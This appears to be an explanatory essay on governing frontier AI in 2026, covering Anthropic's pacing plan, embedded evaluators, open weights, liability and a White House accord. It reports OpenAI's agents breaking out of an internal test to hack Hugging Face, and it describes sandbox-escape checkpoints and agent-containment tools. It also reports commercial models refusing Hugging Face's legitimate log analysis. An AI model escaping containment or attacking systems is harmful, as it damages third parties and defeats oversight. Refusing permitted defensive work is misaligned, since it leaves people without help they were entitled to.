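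### The same argument at other companies

OpenAI made a similar argument five years before *Core Views*. In its 2018 charter, it wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to address AGI's effects on society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised that if a careful project with compatible values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

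Google DeepMind places more emphasis on what happens if rivals don't follow. When it updated its safety framework in February 2025, it recommended its security measures to the whole industry, because one developer's precautions achieve much less if others don't take them. On this view, each company's safety depends on others adopting good practices, and it can't assume they will.

Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI, dropped the commercial half of the argument. It announced that a safe superintelligence would be its only product, which it said would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. It planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. Until it has a product to sell, it has no customers who could compare it with its rivals. Its case depends mainly on careful people building superintelligence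 first, which is close to the meaning of "race to the top" that Amodei rejects.

By late July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies had signed a joint statement asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow automated AI development. The signatories included the heads of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence and the chief scientist of OpenAI. Within a day of Amodei's September essay, Hassabis had joined Altman and Musk in publicly agreeing with him, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

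### Why slow down in 2026 but not in 2023

Amodei calls his new policy pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safeguards can keep up. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn about alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about what can go wrong. Amodei thinks spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

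Two developments persuaded him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

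The comparison with bacteria fits poorly with *Core Views*. If safety researchers could learn so little about alignment from the best models of 2023, they needed those models less than Anthropic said at the time. Amodei could reply that a company had to start early to be at the frontier when it mattered, but that is a different reason from needing the models for research.

As recently as January 2026, Amodei also considered slowing down essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed, according to *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026). That problem remains, and he now deals with it by limiting how much to slow down. He still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

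### The September plan

The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives a team of outside assessors lasting, employee-like access. They check its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
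3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed only to embedded evaluators and called on governments to require the same of its rivals. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without the company's editorial control. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's access had begun.

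The first results show the value and limits of this access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Few companies invite outsiders to disagree with them in public. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could share its main conclusions, but readers can't fully check them. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objects that bank supervision works because government penalties back it up.

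Parekh reports that Amodei wants democracies to coordinate through checkpoints tied to what a model can do. For example, a model that can break out of common sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software, would need certified alignment properties before release. Amodei also wants an antitrust waiver so that competitors can discuss limits. Hanley and Rao call this request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

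He is less hopeful about China. He thinks a ban on using AI for biological weapons is feasible, but that a global body for testing models before release would be hard to give real power. He considers a treaty limiting recursive self-improvement, like those from the Cold War arms talks, barely possible, and a full pause unlikely any time soon. He wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China because democracies can slow down only as far as their lead allows.

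### Five principles for a law

In November, Amodei named five elements that US legislation should contain at a minimum. Anthropic has taken voluntary steps towards each, but some of these steps fall well short of what he asks of lawmakers.

| Principle | What Amodei wants from the law | What Anthropic does now |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A duty to assess the risks of frontier models | Publishes risk reports |
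| Testing and auditing | In his June proposal, mandatory outside tests and government power to block a release | Uses outside evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Gives METR this access |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first | Will wait 14 days, as an experiment |
| Pacing the frontier | Slower growth in capabilities across the industry | Delayed its next model's main training by at least six weeks |

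The waiting period begins when a company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. Until it ends, the company may not use that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei wants an agency to be able to lengthen this period substantially. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its rivals do too. He calculates that if AI were six generations from escaping human control, 14-day waits would gain a total of 84 days. Even that may be an overestimate, since researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

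The two essays are also in some tension. By Parekh's account, Amodei thought in September that companies could game limits on the ingredients of progress, such as the internal use of AI for AI research, more easily than checkpoints based on capability. The waiting period is such a limit. A company could describe capabilities research as something else, or dispute whether a new model advances the frontier, so the rule would need evaluators who can see what the company's researchers are doing.

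Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said that the delay freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems, and that no incident had prompted it.

He also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he adds that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulators would more naturally ask for the opposite on both points, though it is not yet clear what Anthropic will support once Congress begins negotiating.

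### "Being ahead also accelerates the field"

Amodei concedes that the leading company in a race to the top can pull others upward with more force, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". This is the weak point in the argument, because a company must keep improving its models to stay ahead, and every improvement gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Anthropic recognized the danger in 2023, when it wrote that it must make every effort to keep safety-motivated research from accelerating the deployment of dangerous technologies.

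If Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk from AI, then any time Anthropic's presence has cut from the development schedule has increased that risk, perhaps by a lot. A company that improved everyone's safety practices but brought dangerous systems a year closer might have done more harm than good. How much Anthropic has sped up its rivals is a separate, historical question.

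In a footnote, Amodei says that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead, since Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practice. Staying slightly behind might preserve much of the influence while doing less to encourage the race to superintelligence. *Core Views* argues only against falling far behind. Yet in September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the AI race. A strategy that works best for a dominant company also works against keeping power dispersed, however good that company's intentions are.

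Pacing would ease the problem if it bound every developer, because the leader couldn't then push the others to go faster than the common limit. Anthropic can't achieve this alone. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With a gap that small, waiting hurts Anthropic's competitive position, and a rival can soon take the lead and advance the frontier anyway.

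## The case for commercial development

Defenders of commercial development argue that competition between developers protects the public. If one company's AI system fails, its customers can switch to another, so they don't need a developer with a special mission. Defenders add that early release exposes faults while they are still easy to fix, that competition spreads the benefits of AI, and that delaying release also harms people.

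### Safety as something customers pay for

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was the most prominent defender of this view in 2026. At a G20 event in September, he said governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" rather than hypothetical harm. He compared AI to cars, suggesting that the technology can become safer as it advances, as Hong reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (2026). Huang accepts that safety concerns are legitimate, but he thinks safety is mainly a job for engineers and that "scaring people is unnecessary", according to Hong's *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (2026).

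Nvidia's own products give him some support. In late September, about two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, Nvidia launched a set of tools for controlling AI agents. One tool, OpenShell, runs an agent in an isolated environment with restricted access to files, networks and credentials. Another, Sentry, monitors the agent from separate processors, and Nvidia says it can stop the agent within milliseconds if it tries to get out. An Nvidia vice-president said the tools could have prevented the Hugging Face attack if frontier companies had used them in their tests. Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, but it did launch the tools quickly when customers were worried, as the theory predicts.

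The car comparison gives Huang's case less support than it seems to. Cars did become safer, but partly because governments made seat belts and crash standards compulsory. Car buyers also care most about the people inside, and will pay more readily for an airbag than for a bonnet that is softer on pedestrians. Hugging Face was a third party in the July attack, as a pedestrian is when hit by a car.

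### Release early, while mistakes are cheap

Sam Altman of OpenAI is the main advocate of gradual deployment. According to Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, by 2024 he had long argued that releasing AI to the public was the best way to find and defuse its misuses, and most AI makers had come to agree.

In this argument, a developer releases a model only somewhat more capable than the last one. Millions of people then use it in ways no test team would have thought of, and some of those uses go wrong while the model still can't do much damage. The developer fixes what it can, while schools, courts and employers adjust, so society is better prepared for the next model. If the developer had worked in secret for ten years instead, all the faults would appear at once, in a far more powerful system. "Society and the model will evolve together," Altman said in an August interview,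 which SiliconANGLE covered in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

Experience so far gives this some support. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) recalls how little changed when chatbots passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine must seem human in conversation. Sharp's *Some of All Fears* (2026) points out that Amodei and other OpenAI researchers thought GPT-2 too dangerous to release in 2019. Sharp calls such models "relatively innocuous technology" and thinks AI leaders have been overreacting ever since, including to the Hugging Face attack, which did little lasting damage.

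The warning about GPT-2 was premature, but that doesn't show that a warning about agents able to break into companies is premature too. Gradual deployment works only if faults become visible in ordinary use, the damage is small enough to repair, and the developer has time to learn from one model before releasing the next. Weak models' faults must also resemble those of strong ones. The Hugging Face attack didn't meet the first condition, because OpenAI's agents broke out during an internal test, before any customer could have reported a problem.

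Altman seems to think the method has a limit. On November 30, 2026, he wrote that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", as Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). He would raise the limits as confidence in safety measures grows. Such limits make sense if some mistakes would be too large to learn from.

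Other defenders of fast development disagree with him about the danger. Huang told CBS that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030, and called Altman and Amodei irresponsible for their warnings. Yann LeCun, then an executive at Meta, gave a more technical reason in 2024, writing that researchers needed at least "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat" before worrying about how to control machines much smarter than people. That remark is now out of date, because by November 2026 AI had written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove since 1859.

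### Downloadable models

Competition between closed services still leaves each customer dependent on whichever company runs the model. Supporters of open weights want people to be able to keep a copy of the model. Fortune (2026) reported that on July 24, 2026, Huang used his first post on X to share an open letter from 25 companies supporting open weights. More than 200 companies and other organisations have since signed the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026).

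The signatories first argue on economic grounds that a start-up, university or public agency can build on an open model without training its own or "paying frontier-model prices for every task". It can also adapt the model, keep its data on its own machines, and avoid lock-in to one supplier. Competition then spreads from models to chips, cloud services and applications, they say, and prices fall. They also argue that reliance on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", whereas outsiders can examine open models and fix their weaknesses.

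The list includes Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen's investment firm; Cohere, which Aidan Gomez co-founded; and Microsoft, where Mustafa Suleyman runs AI. David Sacks, a White House adviser, has also championed open weights, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). But a company's signature on a letter about open weights isn't evidence that its leaders share Andreessen's politics or the administration's dislike of new regulation.

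OpenAI also signed, although it sells mostly closed models. Its leaders mean something different by spreading power. OpenAI has written that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", and Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, contrasted this with a future where a small group holds it. The Decoder noticed that Altman's alternative to concentration was access for everyone, and that he didn't mention competition among many providers. If a billion people had accounts with one company, they would all have access, but the company would still have the power.

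Open weights do better on that test, but few organisations can afford to train a frontier model from scratch, and whoever downloads one depends on those organisations for the next. Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips, as Axios points out, so even a large number of models might still depend on one dominant hardware supplier.

The July attack supports the security argument. It came from the agents of a company that keeps its best models closed. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the logs, commercial closed models refused the work on security grounds, so its staff used open models on their own machines.

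Amodei objects that a developer can't update or revoke weights once they are public. The signatories concede this and add that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They reply by comparing open weights to open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can read source code and see what it does, but nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way. And if someone finds a way to strip out a model's safeguards, the developer can publish a better version, but an attacker has no reason to install it.

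How much open weights help defenders depends on the kind of attack. In computer security, defenders with the same model can find and fix the flaws that attackers would use. Defence against a biological weapon takes vaccines, hospitals and months of work, which sharing a model doesn't supply. A reader could reasonably favour open weights for models that help only with cyberattacks and oppose them for models that help with biological attacks.

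### The cost of waiting

In September 2026, G20 ministers meeting in North Carolina endorsed *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), which the United States had promoted. One principle is that governments should consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" when they design rules. "We want more growth and innovation around the world," the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said when he announced the accord, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026). Huang, Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg spoke at the meeting. According to OODA Loop, they and US officials argued that strict rules could strangle an industry capable of speeding up growth and curing diseases.

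The administration's position is less absolute than this may suggest. Kratsios told G7 ministers in Montréal that the benefits of AI "will not be fully realized by complete de-regulation", according to Fox News. Huang goes further than Kratsios by describing the warnings themselves as harmful. In an interview that Scribner covered in *Enough predictions* (2026), he said such warnings could frighten young people out of going to college.

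The cost-of-delay argument is correct but incomplete, because safety work done during a delay can also save lives. Suppose a new AI system would lead to treatments that save 10,000 lives a year. A six-month delay would then lead to 5,000 deaths, which matter as much as deaths in an accident. But if safety work in those six months cut the chance of a disaster that kills 10 million people by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save 10,000 lives on average, and the delay would be worth it. If it cut the chance by only a hundredth of a point, it would save 1,000 on average, and the delay would be a mistake. Nobody can measure a difference that small, so people tend to estimate it from what they already believe about the risk.

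The Carolina Principles are about adoption, whereas Amodei's pacing proposals are about training more capable models. A hospital could go on introducing today's systems while developers waited to train the next ones. The delay would deprive people only of the benefits that today's models can't provide, though these might still be large.

Rules may not be the main obstacle to adoption either. Almost 49% of American adults now use AI chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to a survey in TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious*. The article quotes Altman, who blamed the slow pace on people's old habits. If he is right, lighter regulation would speed adoption less than its supporters hope.

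The figure is still good evidence that commercial release has put AI within ordinary people's reach. Few technologies have spread to half the adult population so soon. The figure is weaker evidence of benefit, because people also use things that harm them. Altman wrote in November that AI was "helping us find treatments for diseases", but only results in patients can show how much good those treatments do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis establishes that AI can make major discoveries, but a company can make them with a model it never sells, so it remains unclear whether the public owes such discoveries to commercial release.

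### Harm that falls on someone else

Markets correct some faults much better than others. If a coding assistant writes broken code, the buyer notices within the hour, suffers the consequences and can cancel. If a hiring program marks women down, the employer who bought it may notice nothing, because the good candidates the program rejected never work there. The harm falls on the applicants, who can't cancel because they aren't the customers. Economists call this an external harm, meaning one that falls on someone outside the sale.

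A sensible, well-informed company with no malicious intent might still do too little to prevent accidents. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident by one percentage point. On average it prevents $10 million of damage, so the public should want it. But if the developer and its customers would bear only a tenth of the damage, the precaution is worth $1 million to them, and they will skip it.

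Timing causes a similar problem. Emotional dependence on a chatbot can build up over months, while the user enjoys the product and the company counts them as a loyal customer. If the harm is a rare catastrophe, customers may get no chance to learn. Until it happens, a company that skipped the precautions looks the same as one that didn't need them, except that its prices are lower. Huang's rule that governments should wait for actual harm therefore suits small, frequent faults but works very badly for the ones people fear most.

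### Character.AI

Character.AI let people chat with bots modelled on celebrities and fictional characters, or make their own. Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas launched the company in 2021 after leaving Google, and it soon reached a $1 billion valuation, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026). State attorneys general later cited more than 20 million monthly users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), so by the usual commercial measures the public wanted the product.

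In 2024 Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Other families later sued, alleging that the chatbots had given children sexual content or encouraged suicide, self-harm or violence.

Customers seem to have corrected very little of this. When the company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, it still described its user base as "large and engaged", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company said that high costs, possible legal liabilities and regulators' attention had left it unable to bring in enough cash. Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, also mentions significant trouble with revenue. Spending more than it earned hurt Character.AI, but it would have hurt a perfectly safe company too. The lifelike conversation that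 the families blamed also attracted users, and the parents most likely to object often didn't use the product themselves.

The lawsuits achieved more. After they began, the company added pop-ups directing users to mental health resources. In October 2025, about a year after Garcia sued, it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its bots. In January 2026 it agreed to settle five cases, including hers. But families had to suffer the harm before they could sue, and a settlement doesn't decide whether the chatbots caused a death, so other companies have no ruling to follow.

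Public officials acted more slowly. Senate Democrats began asking about Character.AI's safety practices in 2025, before it restricted users under 18, and may deserve some credit for that change. Kentucky filed its own complaint. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", including age checks and the handling of users' data. They alleged that the company had marketed its bots as harmless while knowing they were dangerous. According to Egypt Independent, Character.AI hoped to complete a court-supervised sale by the end of the year and said it would otherwise shut the platform down. Disney had already agreed to pay $20 million for some of the company's intellectual property.

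The company introduced its first important restriction on children's use roughly four years after its launch, under the threat of damages. That counts against relying on customers alone, but it also suggests that courts can change a company's behaviour without a new law about AI.

### What liability can and can't cover

Huang would be content with that, since he wants companies to answer for harm under existing law before legislators write anything new. Trump has also said that existing civil and criminal law is enough. Huang accuses the executives who warn of doom of wanting "to be relieved of the laws we do have". Gebru makes almost the same accusation from the opposite side of the debate. The accusation doesn't fit Amodei's view that new rules shouldn't shield companies from lawsuits.

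In principle, liability closes the gap completely. If the developer in the earlier example had to pay for the whole $1 billion accident, the $2 million precaution would be worth $10 million to it, so it would take it. Officials would not need to work out which safeguards are best, because the developer would have a strong incentive to find out. Third parties could sue too, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have a remedy.

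To win compensation for harm from an AI system, people have to know that the system harmed them and be able to prove it. A job applicant may never learn that a program rejected her. Open weights make compensation harder to win, because the person who misuses a downloaded model may be impossible to find. A court could hold the developer responsible, but if developers had to pay for everything strangers did with their models, few would publish the weights. Someone who defends commercial development by citing both legal liability and open weights therefore has to give up part of one argument.

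A company also can't pay more than it has. Character.AI reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million, and anyone with a claim against it now has to share them with other creditors. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it could cause more harm than it can pay for. If a company with $100 million could cause a $10 billion accident, cutting the chance of that accident by one percentage point would be worth $100 million to the public but only $1 million to the company, because the company can't lose more than its $100 million.

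The largest developers have far more to lose than smaller ones, so liability gives them a reason to guard against much bigger accidents. Compulsory insurance could do the same for smaller developers. But an engineered pandemic could cost more than any developer and its insurers could pay together, and once losses pass that limit, a worse disaster costs the developer nothing extra.

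## The case for public authority over every developer

Relying on either careful companies or competitive markets leaves developers to decide how much danger to create for other people. Some critics reject this arrangement because the people an AI system might injure have no say in the company that builds it. They want a public body to set the limits and stop any developer that exceeds them. In their view, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI should set its own limits, however trustworthy it is, just as a chemical plant should not write its own pollution limits.

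Two groups that disagree about much else share this view. One consists of safety advocates outside the companies who think the danger is too great for any firm to manage. The Future of Life Institute, led by the physicist Max Tegmark, called in 2025 for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wants an international agreement to halt the work.

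Critics of corporate power worry about AI companies' wealth and influence, however capable AI turns out to be. They include Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University; Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden; and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large technology companies.

### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, 27, left Anthropic on September 8, 2026. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. The post had 104 million views by the next day, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026).

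In his reply, which became famous for its estimate of the chance of extinction, Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". If he is right on both points, good intentions at a safety-focused company aren't enough, which is the main premise of the case for outside authority.

Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*, was less impressed by Coxon. He doesn't trust Anthropic either, but he wanted stronger evidence of what Coxon had seen in a few months there, and he pointed out that Coxon was wrong to claim that nothing ever leaks from the company. These are fair criticisms of Coxon as a witness, but they do little to weaken the case for regulation, because OpenAI had already disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

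### Karpf's reply to Amodei

Karpf published a response within a week of Amodei's September essay. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts precautions for fear of being overtaken. He also believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but says he can't believe the same of Altman or Musk.

Karpf objects that a sincere executive still has a company to run. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, and had just made a profit two quarters in a row. Amodei was worried enough to ask the whole industry to slow down, but "not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf concludes that Amodei puts the business ahead of his worry.

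Each step of the three-step plan sounds good in outline, but Karpf thinks they all benefit Anthropic, because Amodei wants governments to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Only its rivals would have to change their habits. Karpf also expects Anthropic to revise any proposal that gets in its way.

Karpf instead wants the government to act as an adversary to AI companies. He thinks they would slow themselves down to avoid being "fined out of existence" if they were liable whenever their products hacked a website and the government enforced this strictly. Some of this may not need new laws, and Karpf cites Khan's view that the FTC could be much more aggressive in enforcing the rules and holding the industry liable for harm.

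The share sale is a poor test of how worried someone is, because a company can put off going public and keep racing on private money. Later that month Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the company was meanwhile seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

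The point about competitive advantage is better, but it can't distinguish a principled company from a calculating one, because both would adopt a precaution first and then ask for a law requiring it. A more useful test is whether Amodei supports rules that could hurt Anthropic, and he has supported some. His June proposal would let the government block a release, including one of Anthropic's, so Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Karpf is more convincing when he predicts that no company will campaign for penalties that could bankrupt it. Someone else has to set those penalties, however sincere the company's leaders are.

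### Who pays the evaluators, and who can dismiss them

The sharpest dispute is over embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to bank supervisors, but Karpf thinks the comparison fails without government penalties. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. He often sees Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and top engineers attract offers in the tens or hundreds of millions. He argues that only funders with a stake in Anthropic would pay evaluators similar salaries. If evaluators earned a fifth as much, he argues, the good ones would soon apply for jobs at the company they were checking, and the rest would be outmatched.

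Bank examiners face the same temptation. US law partly addresses it by barring senior examiners from working for a bank they oversaw until a year after they leave. Anthropic and its evaluators could agree to a similar rule now.

Karpf thinks the closest precedent is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of Enron, an energy company that concealed its debts until it collapsed in 2001. Enron chose Andersen, paid it for the audit and also bought consulting from it. The comparison is a good warning about auditors' financial ties to their clients, but it complicates Karpf's own remedy, because the law already required Enron to have an auditor. Congress responded in 2002 by creating a board to inspect auditors and banning them from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A law that only required every developer to hire an evaluator would therefore repeat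 the arrangement that failed.

The day after Karpf's essay appeared, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's staff will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards.

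Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic's money, but that is only partly reassuring, because the Andersen partners who handled Enron's account had a great deal to lose even though its fees were less than 1% of Andersen's revenue. (Accenture began as Andersen's consulting business and broke away in 2000, before the scandal.)

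METR, whose six evaluators arrived in October, has fewer commercial ties. In August the non-profit announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Most objections to METR concern its staff and its authority. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can take back.

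Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. METR itself said in an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had never intended to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability".

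More money can fix a shortage of staff. The social ties will be harder to loosen while so few people have the skills, though METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over the early warning threshold suggests that the ties haven't kept METR quiet. The lack of authority is the most serious of the three problems, because nothing obliged Anthropic to act on that disagreement.

Anthropic has at least set some terms. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, but METR may disclose any removal and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material.

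Anthropic also says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate. That rule may soon need interpreting, because Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face about a similar role, and Shultz notes that Nvidia, an investor in Anthropic, has bought Hugging Face for $12.9 billion.

If the law backed evaluators, they could stay even after a company wanted them to leave. A regulator, rather than the company, would decide what they could see and whom they reported to. If they found something wrong, it could fine the developer or hold back the model. It would then matter less who paid the evaluators. American banks, for example, supply most of the budget of one of their main regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, through compulsory fees. Most importantly, the regulator could send evaluators into companies that had never invited any, which matters because the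 developer that most needs checking is unlikely to volunteer.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The government has so far chosen a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with executives from six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. The accord takes its name from Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks for at companies training and deploying frontier models:

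1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this work, receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

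The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord says laws may eventually follow, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

Large banks have similar internal layers, but with a government supervisor above them. The accord's highest authority is a committee of the company's own board. This weakness was clear on the day of the signing, when the New York Times reported, as Basu noted, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that hears such warnings directly might do better, but if it doesn't, the accord gives nobody outside the company the power to step in.

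Still, all six companies have now accepted outside evaluation in principle. They will find it harder to call a law that requires it unreasonable.

### Rules that both research camps can support

People in AI ethics and AI safety often want the same rules, even when they distrust each other's reasons. A member of the safety community argued in Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* (2024) that both camps had supported President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the European Union's AI Act, and wanted compulsory evaluations, standards and more democratic oversight.

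On this account, their common opponent was industry lobbying. Companies and trade associations took up two-thirds of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023. IBM had around ten full-time lobbyists working on AI and Meta had thirty. OpenAI said publicly that it wanted regulation but lobbied to weaken the AI Act. While Meta was fighting regulation, Nick Clegg, then a senior executive there, urged people to set aside "speculative future risks" and attend to current problems. The ethics critics ask for nearly the same thing.

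Both measures had something for each camp. The AI Act restricts uses such as social scoring and automated hiring, and puts separate duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Biden's order told federal agencies to deal with discrimination, and made developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. The two camps could support the same text without agreeing on priorities. But such measures don't always last. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

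The alliance is weaker where one camp's main demand makes little sense to the other. For example, Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban the development of superintelligence. Someone who considers superintelligence a fantasy has little reason to campaign for a ban, and may worry that banning it would make the companies' boasts sound credible.

The two camps could back the same moratorium on data centres and then disagree about the exceptions. If a company promised to use a new site only to run today's models, many safety advocates could accept that, because the company would train nothing more dangerous there. Campaigners who object to the site's demand for power, or to what today's models do to workers, would gain nothing from the promise. A new agency would face a similar choice every year when deciding how many inspectors to send to frontier laboratories and how many to employers and police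 forces.

### Whether governments would do better

Public authority helps only if the government uses it well. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He writes that AI models could barely program four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the largest AI companies. A detailed law on testing could be out of date before it took effect. Karpf's liability rule would stay current longer, since a company's duty to pay for break-ins by its agents doesn't have to be rewritten when the agents improve. Disasters too large for any company to pay for would require an agency with the power to update technical rules without waiting for the legislature.

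Officials may also understand less than the companies do. Even with access to Anthropic's private data, METR found that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain too. A government that pays less than METR would struggle to recruit people who could judge such evidence. Developers' secrets would also be hard to protect. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including one in which attackers stole a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a regulator holding every developer's secrets would attract more determined thieves.

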